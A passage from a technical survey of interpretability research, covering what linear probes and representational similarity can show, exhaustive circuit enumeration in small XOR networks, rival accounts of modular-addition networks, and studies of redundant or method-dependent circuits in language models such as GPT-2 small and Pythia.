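In Nielsen and colleagues' construction, the readout vectors all have the same length and point in different directions. The second model assigns these vectors to different labels and moves the representations to match, so each input's representation is still closest to the correct label's vector but has different neighbours. As the readout vectors grow longer, both models give the same label a probability close to 1 for each input. When the length increased from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models' output distributions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical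 correlation, which is 1 for linearly related representations, never exceeded 0.001.

They saw a similar rearrangement in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations. Images of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one model, and between automobiles and horses in another. The models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the models' outputs were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes. On an artificial task, wider networks learned more similar representations.

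Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) showed in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that if two models' logits, the scores before the softmax, are close on average, their representations must be close to linearly related. This is a stricter condition than a small KL divergence, which guarantees similar representations only when no label's probability falls below some minimum τ, and then only weakly. The squared distance between the logits can be up to 4·(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

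This matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. In an image experiment, a student trained to minimise the KL divergence lost concepts that a linear readout could recover from the teacher. A student trained to match the logits preserved them much better.

### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe is trained to predict some property of the input, such as its language or sentiment, from a linear function of a network's activations. If an invertible affine map changes the activations, composing the old probe with the inverse map produces a new linear probe that gives every input the same score. Such maps therefore preserve whether an accurate probe exists, but they can change its weights.

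The table shows which statements remain true under each kind of map. The representations of minimum-norm linear networks that compute the same function can differ only by rotations and reflections. The other two columns cover the maps by which models with equal outputs can differ under the diversity conditions.

| Statement | Rotation or reflection | Invertible linear map | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|
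| A linear probe with a bias can read the property | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two differences between representations are parallel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A linear probe without a bias can read the property | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.9 | Yes | No | No |
| The property lies along the direction of greatest variance | Yes | No | No |
| One particular neuron carries the property | No | No | No |

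*All or None* extends the first row to some models that fail the diversity condition. Suppose a linear probe on a text's representation predicts how the model would answer an added question, such as "Is the text written in English?". If the probe uses only the part of the representation that affects the model's outputs, and the same is true of the words in the answer, every model with the same outputs has such a probe. Parallel differences are also guaranteed only within that part. Researchers often see them in plots of whole representations. Marconato and colleagues take this as a sign that something besides the outputs, perhaps the training method, favours regular representations.

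The row on cosine similarity has a practical counterpart in recommender systems, which predict a user's preferences from inner products of user and item vectors. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that rescaling the coordinates of one set of vectors and applying the inverse rescaling to the other leaves the predictions unchanged but alters the cosines between items. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts this result but proves that constraining the vectors to unit length during training removes the freedom to rescale.

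Lee and Kondor asked which families of probes are closed under affine maps, so that changing coordinates never makes a readable property unreadable. Among families that have finitely many adjustable coefficients and contain all sums and multiples of their probes, only the polynomials up to some fixed degree are closed. The simplest useful case is degree one, which gives linear probes with a bias. Probes restricted to a few chosen neurons or products of neurons are not closed. In one test, a full quadratic probe gave the same scores after 20 random affine maps, while a sparse probe restricted to its original 50 terms failed completely.

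A linear probe can miss information that is present in a representation. Lee and Kondor encoded two signs, each +1 or −1, in a 64-dimensional representation and tested whether probes could tell if the signs were equal. A linear probe was right half the time, no better than guessing, while a quadratic probe was always right. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar case in language models, where a nonlinear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than linear ones.

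A linear probe can succeed even when the variables it recovers linearly explain little of the features' variance. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, generated data from two hidden variables. A linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from about 100 features of an untrained network with random weights. They then measured how much of the features' variance the two variables could explain linearly. With 1,024 features, the share was about 20 per cent in the random network, 78 per cent in a trained one and 99 per cent in one trained with a penalty on large weights, although a linear probe worked almost perfectly on all three.

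The reverse test distinguishes networks that the ordinary probe does not, but its result isn't invariant under linear maps. Stretching one direction and compensating in the next layer changes the share of variance without changing the output. The test therefore describes the geometry of one network, which the network's function doesn't determine.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that activations can retain information from earlier processing that later layers never use. In the linear network that outputs 6x₁, a probe would recover x₂ perfectly from the hidden layer, although x₂ has no effect on the output. Another network that computes the same function might not encode x₂.

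Probes can still transfer between models whose outputs differ. Lee and Kondor trained probes on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B and transferred them to Mistral-7B, using unlabelled texts to align the directions the probes use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the transferred probes scored 0.97 for sentiment and 0.93 for toxicity, close to their original scores of 0.98. The score for jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safety training) fell from 0.97 to 0.67. The theorem on equal outputs doesn't cover models whose outputs differ, so each transferred probe needs its own test.

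Researchers also apply probes to middle layers, where the theorems about final layers don't hold. Lee and Kondor expect the freedom there to be different and perhaps only approximate. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) gives a near-uniqueness result for such layers, up to rigid transformations, which preserve distances. Equal outputs alone can't guarantee this, because even a linear network can stretch its hidden layer and compensate in the next one. A guarantee for middle layers must therefore also restrict how later layers use them.

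## Small networks analysed completely

Several explanations may fit a network even if its weights are known. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) set out to count them by training networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. They asked whether only one would meet the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability.

The networks learned logic gates, functions whose inputs and output are each 0 or 1. The main example is XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues tested two strategies: finding a circuit and then working out what it computes, and starting from an algorithm and looking for it inside the network.

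### Starting from a circuit

Two hidden neurons are enough to compute XOR:

s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), t = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), output = s − 2t.

| Inputs | s | t | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The circuit-first search goes through the possible subsets of neurons and connections. For each subset, it removes everything else and compares the remaining circuit's outputs with the full network's. A circuit is perfect if its error is zero. If outputs above 0.5 count as 1, only the whole network is perfect in this example. Without t, for example, the output for two 1s is 2 instead of 0.

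The analyst then has to say what each neuron in the circuit does. A reading gives every neuron a cut-off, above which its activation counts as 1 and below which it counts as 0. The reading is consistent if every neuron behaves like a logic gate on its input neurons. With cut-offs of 0.5, s is an OR gate, t is an AND gate, and the output is 1 when s is 1 and t is 0.

Raising the cut-off for s to 1.5 turns s into an AND gate as well. Both neurons then count as 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), although the network gives different outputs for these two inputs. No gate can produce two different outputs from the same values, so this reading fails.

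### Starting from an algorithm

One algorithm for XOR computes A = (x₁ or x₂) and B = (x₁ and x₂), then returns 1 if A is 1 and B is 0. The algorithm-first search looks for mappings, which match A and B to neurons in the network. The natural mapping here assigns A to s and B to t.

An interchange intervention tests a mapping between an algorithm's variables and a network's neurons. The experimenter runs the network on a base input, patches in the activations that a variable's neurons have on a source input, and makes the same swap in the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines *interchange intervention accuracy* as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

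Take (1, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, and swap B.

1. In the algorithm, A stays at 1 and B changes from 1 to 0, so the output changes from 0 to 1.
2. In the network, s stays at 2 and t changes from 1 to 0, so the output changes from 0 to 2, which counts as 1.

The two agree here and for every other choice of base, source and variable, so the mapping has perfect accuracy. The test needs the base and source to differ, because if they are the same, a swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

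Known weights can rule out an algorithm as an explanation of the network even if it solves the task correctly. XOR can also be computed as "(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and not x₁)", but both hidden neurons depend only on the sum of the inputs. They have the same values for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so they can't carry the value of "x₁ and not x₂", which is true only for (1, 0).

### What the enumeration found

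Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in their XOR network. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500 circuit-interpretation pairs in total. Starting from just two candidate algorithms, they also found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. The criteria therefore did not determine which part of the network performs the computation or which algorithm it implements.

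They repeated the search on many networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer. For the algorithm-first strategy, they counted minimal mappings, which include no unnecessary neurons.

| Search | Median at width 2 | Median at width 5 | Networks with exactly one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 readings | 910,000 readings | None |
| Algorithm first | 8 mappings | 3,700 mappings | Under 2 per cent |

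Some growth is unavoidable because the number of subsets rises exponentially with the number of neurons. The last column is more informative, since it shows that a unique explanation was rare even among networks with only a few neurons.

Networks trained on logic gates may have many explanations because the task is too easy. A network with more neurons than its task requires has room for redundant pathways, just as it has room for redundant weights. The enumeration partly supports this, since networks trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, which also trained small networks on Boolean tasks, found that simpler tasks led to more redundant circuits and that wider hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparse networks were only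 weakly associated with uniqueness.

These two effects oppose each other in large models, which learn many tasks but also have very wide layers. As a step towards realistic data, Méloux and colleagues analysed a classifier of handwritten digits and found 3,209 perfect circuits. They left open whether the problem persists beyond toy models, but both Makou and colleagues and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) have since reported rival circuits in language models.

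### How many of the explanations conflict?

Counting explanations overstates their disagreement if some are equivalent. In the two-neuron network, the output gate can be read as "s and not t" or as "s XOR t". These count as two explanations, but the gates differ only when s is 0 and t is 1. That never happens, because t is 1 only when two inputs are 1, and s is 1 whenever at least one input is.

Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings for an example circuit, but these use only six different sets of cut-offs. Readings with the same cut-offs differ only in what a gate would do with combinations that no input produces. If counting each set of cut-offs once also reduced the total fourfold throughout the main XOR network, each circuit would still have about 134 readings, but one example isn't enough to establish the true figure.

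The algorithm-first counts are also inflated because they include equivalent formulas written in different ways. For example, "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", and at least two pairs of formulas in a published list use the same neurons and differ only in this way.

Different cut-offs are a less clear case. A neuron that adds two binary inputs takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It can be read as an OR gate with a cut-off of 0.5 or as an AND gate with a cut-off of 1.5, and both readings can be consistent in a network with enough other neurons. Both are coarse descriptions of a neuron that counts its active inputs. The conflict arises partly because every neuron has to be described as a logic gate, and allowing counting as a description would remove it.

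The circuits can overlap or contain one another. The whole network always reproduces its own behaviour, so it qualifies as a perfect circuit. For it to be the only one, every smaller circuit would have to fail to reproduce that behaviour, which few people would expect of a network with any redundancy. Two nested circuits may describe the same mechanism with and without some unnecessary parts.

Not all the rivals disappear in this way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a later paper by three of the four researchers, points out that many incompatible circuits remained after selecting for both faithfulness and minimality. Two circuits that run through different neurons can each reproduce every output and still conflict, by making opposite predictions about the effect of removing one of those neurons.

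### Would stricter criteria help?

*Dead Salmons* gives a simple proof that preferring the smallest circuit can fail to single one out when the output is overdetermined. Let two neurons A and B each copy a single binary input X, and let the output be "A or B". There are two smallest circuits, one for each neuron. Exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no preference for simplicity that treats the two neurons alike can choose between the circuits.

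Intervening on the neurons is a stricter test. If someone sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B leaves out A and predicts 0. The circuit that contains only A fails in the same way when someone sets B to 1. Of the four possible circuits (neither neuron, either one, or both), only the one with both neurons predicts the result of every intervention. A search for the smallest circuit would have discarded it.

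*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four notions of a minimal circuit, using a network that combines its neurons with XOR. Suppose the output is v₁ XOR v₂ XOR v₃, where v₂ and v₃ are always equal. Because v₂ and v₃ cancel, removing both never changes the output, but removing only one changes it whenever they are 1. An analyst who tests one neuron at a time would therefore keep all three and call the circuit minimal, although v₁ alone is enough.

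Interchange interventions can also distinguish between interpretations that make the same predictions on ordinary inputs. If we run the two-neuron XOR network on the base input (0, 0) but replace t with its value from (1, 1), then s is 0 and t is 1, a combination that never occurs naturally. The network outputs −2, which counts as 0. This matches "s and not t", which predicts 0, but not "s XOR t", which predicts 1. As with idle connections in ReLU networks, the difference appears only in a state the network never enters without intervention, so it matters only if the explanation is meant to cover such states.

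In general, adding interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. *Dead Salmons* concedes that this is of limited help in a large network, where redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts and nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish them. The LessWrong post *comparing across possible worlds* shows how far the approach can get in a very small network, a tanh network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained on XOR. Several circuits matched the network's behaviour, and tests of whether a circuit was sufficient or necessary did not distinguish them.

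Two further tests measured whether the rest of the network could produce the behaviour without the circuit, and whether disturbing the rest of the network would disrupt the behaviour. One set of neurons scored highest on both. But several sets of connections between those neurons were still tied on every test, so the experiment identified the relevant neurons but not the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and the measure becomes weaker still if mappings are more flexible. They matched variables to neurons. Other researchers first transform the activations, so that a variable can correspond to a direction or a curved surface in the space of activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if any transformation is allowed, some alignment between network and algorithm always exists. It also reports finding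 such alignments in networks that could not do the task. A perfect score therefore means little without a limit on the transformation's complexity, because the transformation can supply the structure that the analyst hoped to find in the network.

Méloux and colleagues accept that the criteria may be too permissive. Their 2025 paper discusses stricter criteria and a framework that requires several complementary kinds of evidence before an explanation counts as valid. They also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to predict behaviour or help someone control it, so uniqueness may not be needed. That reply is consistent with the enumeration, but it changes what an analyst may claim after finding one perfect circuit, since a search that stops at the first success gives no information about the alternatives.

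### The clock and the pizza

Exhaustive enumeration is impossible for most networks, but researchers have analysed somewhat larger ones by hand. A common task is modular addition, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. Modulus n gives only n² pairs of inputs, so an analyst can check them all.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues described how a small transformer solved addition modulo n, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) proposed that some networks solve it differently. In both accounts, the network places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/n. It does this for several frequencies k, where k is the number of times the numbers wind around the circle.

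**The clock** adds the two angles. This requires multiplying coordinates of the two points, and the result is a point at the angle of a + b. Each possible answer c then gets the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n),

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

**The pizza** averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, in a direction that the network then doubles. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 3 points towards 2, and doubling gives 4. The midpoint of 7 and 9 points towards 8, and doubling gives 16, which is also 4. The doubling needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute easily. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), the scores are

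|cos(πk(a − b)/n)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If the two numbers are almost opposite, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction has little effect. With modulus 59 and inputs 0 and 29, the factor is 0.03 for frequency k = 1 but almost 1 for k = 2. A pizza network can therefore use other frequencies when one fails.

The clock and pizza algorithms can both give the right answer every time, but their scores differ, so they compute different functions. Someone who saw the exact scores could tell the two formulas apart without looking at any weights. The two algorithms therefore don't show that a network's behaviour fails to determine its mechanism.

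The same caution applies to XOR. The network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) agrees with s − 2t on all four binary inputs, but at (0.5, 0.5) it returns 0 where s − 2t returns 1. It also implements the algorithm that the analysis of the two-neuron network ruled out. Two networks that solve the same task may differ in mechanism simply because they compute different functions on inputs outside the task. The enumeration by Méloux and colleagues avoids this complication because all the explanations it counts are of the same XOR network.

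### Do trained networks contain clocks?

Whether trained networks really use two algorithms is disputed. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that they don't. They start from the observation that a typical first-layer neuron receives approximately

cos(2πka/n + φ) + cos(2πkb/n + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts. If the two shifts are equal, this depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle. Adding the points is the pizza's first step, and all neurons of this kind together can carry only two independent numbers per frequency. If the shifts vary independently, the layer keeps the two points separate and carries four.

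They then examined trained models, including a supposed clock and a supposed pizza that the 2023 team had published. In both, two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation among the first-layer neurons of one frequency. Neurons in both models also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which the 2023 team had taken as a sign of the pizza. A network without attention, which received a and b side by side, used four directions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

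The number of independent directions is good evidence because rescaling the neurons can change the percentages but not this number. But it describes only what enters the first layer of neurons. Two networks could start from the same disc of midpoints and process it differently afterwards. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that clock networks skip the averaging step than for the claim that every later step is the same.

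### Rival accounts of group operations

A similar dispute concerns networks that combine permutations. There are 120 permutations, or reorderings, of five objects. The network receives two of them and must output the single permutation equivalent to applying one and then the other. Permutations form a mathematical group under this operation, as do numbers under modular addition.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) concluded that networks turn each permutation into a matrix, multiply the matrices and compare the product with the possible answers. It offered four lines of evidence, including that the networks' scores matched those the algorithm predicts. It also presented the algorithm for modular addition as a special case of this one.

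*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) studied the same task and proposed a different mechanism, based on classes of permutations called cosets. For example, the 24 permutations that send the first object to third place form one coset. A neuron that responds to a single coset narrows down the answer, and several neurons that respond to different cosets can identify it. The paper concluded more generally that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly, because the evidence for a circuit's role in a task is often correlational.

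*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), a third analysis, found structure in the weights that both earlier studies had overlooked, and argued that neither fully explains the models' behaviour. In the XOR enumeration, rival explanations passed every test exactly, whereas here each account left something out, and closer study of the same weights showed what was missing. Disagreement between two analysts therefore does not prove that the weights fail to determine an explanation.

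The 2024 paper also proposes a way to detect such gaps. A good explanation should let a computer prove a lower limit on the network's accuracy with less work than running the network on every input. If the explanation misses part of the mechanism, the provable limit will fall well below the true accuracy. The test measures how complete an explanation is, but two different explanations could both do well on it.

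### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed that clocks, pizzas and ordinary feedforward networks all follow one general algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine any number from 0 to 14. The sum 8 + 11 leaves remainders 1 and 4, and the only number in that range with the same remainders is 4, so 8 + 11 is 4 modulo 15.

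A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so a network uses approximate cosets instead of exact ones. At a given frequency, numbers that lie near each other on the circle form an approximate coset. A neuron is active when the answer falls within a particular stretch of the circle, which leaves many candidates. Another frequency arranges the numbers in a different order, so its stretch contains a different set of candidates. The correct answer is in all the stretches, so it gets the highest total score.

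This description is abstract, but it makes a prediction that could have failed. In an idealised model, McCracken and colleagues proved that a network with m randomly chosen frequencies separates the correct answer from every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2·ln n − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, five frequencies are enough, and a modulus a hundred times as large needs no more than nine. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, both in supposed clocks and pizzas and in feedforward networks. The theorem fits the clock formula more closely than the pizza one because the idealised scores leave out the pizza's extra factor.

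McCracken and colleagues compare their claim to saying that two programs both perform a breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of links, even if one stores its data in a list and the other in a queue. The programs are the same at one level of description and different at another, and the two formulas for modular addition can be compared in the same way.

| Level of description | Are the clock and the pizza the same? |
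|---|---|
| Final answers | Yes |
| Scores for each answer | No, the pizza's depend on a − b |
| Steps of the computation | No, one multiplies and the other averages |
| Approximate Chinese remainder theorem | Yes |

A claim that two networks share a mechanism is therefore incomplete unless it states the level at which they share it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) study when two models share an interpretation, and note that the field still lacks a precise notion of a valid interpretation.

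Competing explanations can become variants of one explanation when described more abstractly, but the abstract description leaves out detail. "The network adds the two numbers" is true of every network that solves the task, but it doesn't explain how any of them does so. The approximate Chinese remainder theorem is more specific and predicts how many frequencies a network will use. It doesn't predict the effect of overwriting a particular neuron, because that depends on how the network implements the algorithm.

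## Repeated explanations of larger models

The language model GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its attention heads and blocks of neurons. The number of possible circuits therefore has 9,781 digits, and no computer could check them all. Instead, researchers explain a larger model several times, changing one thing each time, and see whether the explanation stays the same. If it changes, how they should interpret the change depends on what they held fixed.

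| What varies | What stays fixed | What a changed explanation can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The neurons or connections in the explanation | The weights and the method | Redundancy in the model |
| The settings or the sample of inputs | The weights | Dependence on the method |
| The random start of the tool that extracts features | The weights | Dependence on the method |
| The network itself | The task | Differences between models |

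### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers often support an explanation by overwriting a group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B, and the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers did not change the answer this way. The group clearly matters, but the experiment does not show whether all 18 neurons are necessary or whether removing other neurons would work as well.

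In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Ömer Tekin Yavuz studied these questions in smaller models. Each group had 12 neurons and therefore 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. The main measure was the answer margin, the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for one particular wrong answer.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. The effects of zeroing each selected neuron alone added up almost exactly to the effect of zeroing them together. Zeroing the same neurons also cut the margin by 24 per cent on ten new questions. An analyst might conclude that these neurons store knowledge about capitals.

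Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with those they had on other capital questions, which changed the margin by about 1 per cent or less. The neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. They act much like a bias, supplying an almost constant signal that the answer depends on. Zeroing the neurons removes this signal, whereas swapping values between questions leaves it in place. Both tests used the same weights and neurons, so the results differ because of the choice of replacement value.

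The second experiment used questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model must get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their values from the simpler question of who the main character is. Yavuz counted the answer as flipped if the model then scored the intermediate name, Simba, above the correct one. Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer.

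| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped questions with two disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

The last column counts questions where two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. For those questions, "these neurons produce the change" is true of both subsets, so it doesn't imply that either is necessary.

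Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was unsure. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with an original margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory because the cut-off of 4 was chosen after looking at the results for one model.

Simple arithmetic could explain much of the pattern. Suppose 12 neurons have additive effects, and each lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2.5, any six neurons flip the answer, so either half of the group is enough. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine overlap. The neurons work the same way in both cases. The effects were roughly additive in the real models too, so whether a subset looks unique depends partly on how large the margin was.

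Part of the effect also had nothing to do with Simba. Patching the same neurons with values from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85 to 92 per cent of the margin. Some neurons may therefore push the model towards "Simba", while disturbing others may only weaken "Scar". The neurons are redundant in that different ones can produce the same flip, but not necessarily for the same reason. The counts apply only to the 12 neurons selected, and the interventions covered only the last token of each prompt.

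### Backup heads

Redundancy can also stay hidden until someone disables part of the model. Much of the evidence comes from indirect object identification, a task in which the model should continue "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, in which certain attention heads copy the right name to the output. They also found backup heads that do little in a normal run but take over when the main heads are ablated. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation, which they called the hydra effect.

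Backup heads make single ablations hard to interpret. Suppose a head adds 3 to the answer margin, and a backup head adds 2 when the first is ablated. The experimenter measures a drop of only 1 and underestimates the first head's role in the normal run. An explanation that names only the main heads may describe the normal run correctly, but it is not fully faithful if it predicts the wrong result for an ablation.

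Some redundancy is active even when no part of the model is damaged. Makou and colleagues cite a study of the language model Llama-2 7B in which several parallel pathways produced the answer at the same time, each using a different part of the text.

### Different circuits for the same task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched directly for alternative circuits. They found one circuit for a task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Each circuit had to work with all connections outside it set to zero, which is stricter than the usual test. They call circuits that pass this test sheaves.

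Two circuits found for indirect object identification in GPT-2 had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both always scored the right name higher than the other, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of all those in either circuit. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Eight other benchmark tasks gave similar results, with overlaps between 5 and 11 per cent.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several distinct mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. But when they removed the first circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, slightly below chance, even though the rest still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. The second circuit therefore seems to need some of the 96 connections it shares with the first, unless other connections in the model interfere with it.

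Across 20 runs of the search, the circuits together used 7,382 connections, and only 11 appeared in every run. Those 11 alone gave the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time. Three of them, which form a path from the input through the first block of neurons and one late attention head to the output, reached 86.7 per cent. Circuits from different runs can therefore have few connections in common, even when those few are enough to get most answers right.

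Chen and colleagues tested whether this core was necessary. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. When they excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit more than 80 per cent accurate. But when they split the task by the order in which the two names appear, they found sparse, accurate circuits for each order that used none of the three. Whether a component looks essential therefore depends on how broadly the analyst defines the behaviour.

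The overlap between circuits also depends on how much of the model's behaviour they have to reproduce, because a looser criterion admits more circuits. With edge pruning, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6 per cent when the circuits had to get the name right, and by 34 per cent when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, low-overlap circuits must exist. A circuit's output is roughly a sum of contributions from its connections, and there are so many possible sets of connections that very different ones give nearly the same total. If the model scores the right answer well above the others, small differences in the total don't change its answer. This explains why alternative circuits are easy to find, but it also makes them weaker evidence of how the model works, because a search through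 so many subsets may assemble a set of connections that works in isolation even if the model never uses it as a unit.

### Many circuits, one computation

Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also compute differently. Their main task was to copy from an earlier sequence. For example, if the input is A B C D, some other tokens and then A B C, the model should predict D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data.

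The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. An analyst who compared only their structure might conclude that the model processes rare tokens in a special way. Three further tests suggested otherwise:

- Connections found only with rare tokens also improved performance on common ones, and vice versa.
- In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance.
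- Activations from runs with rare tokens could replace those from runs with common tokens, and the reverse.

Repeated extractions from tokens of similar frequency also produced different circuits. The extraction method removes connections one at a time. When the model has two connections that can replace each other, small differences in the data determine which one the method keeps, so the particular circuit is a product of the method.

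A null result like this is convincing only if the tests can detect a real difference. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained six small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The same tests found the difference in all six. The tests could still have missed very small effects in the Pythia models, or specialisation inside a single component.

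A circuit may look faithful because the evaluation restores connections that the explanation leaves out. When scoring a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those the method rejected. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

Mahale measured how often two reasonable analyses of the same model disagree. The motivation was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Such a document is of little use if a second analyst would write a conflicting one.

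The study examined indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. It combined different options for the search objective, ablation method, altered prompts, evaluation metric, size threshold, prompt wording and random seed, each taken from a published implementation. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where the behaviour mainly occurs (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it is spread.

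Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement. In the others, no circuit met the threshold. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, 41 per cent of the total, placed the behaviour in early layers and called it widely distributed. The next most common, 28 per cent, contradicted this account of the same model by placing the behaviour in late layers and calling it sparse.

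The circuits themselves had a median overlap of only 4 per cent. The figure is low partly because the circuits varied greatly in size, from 10 to 10,000 connections. In about 47 per cent of all pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other, so their overlap could not have exceeded 4 per cent even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

Mahale identifies circuit size as a source of distortion and reports how the results change when it is held fixed.

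| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All combinations | 73.2% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, statement about layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

The last row supports the method. At a fixed size, the discovered circuits led to more consistent statements than random ones, so the method does extract information from the model. When size was not controlled, the discovered circuits looked less stable than random ones, because large random circuits touch every component and so always produce the same statement.

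On average, 27 per cent of pairs disagreed about layers, which is still a lot for an official document. All circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement, but at each smaller size, where circuits are easier to understand, between 34 and 58 per cent of pairs disagreed.

The weights never changed in this study, so the variation shows that the circuits depended on the method. The variation might still be harmless if the circuits were interchangeable, as those of Makou and colleagues seemed to be. Mahale tested this by checking whether two circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60 per cent of examples, hardly more than expected from their accuracies alone. The agreement score was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

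This is evidence that the circuits aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't establish that the model has many rival mechanisms. The circuits' accuracy ranged from 51 per cent, barely above guessing, to 95 per cent, and rose with circuit size. A circuit that performs near chance explains little, so its disagreement with another circuit is weak evidence about the model. Among the accurate circuits, low agreement beyond chance means that they fail on different examples, but they could still reach their correct answers in the same way.

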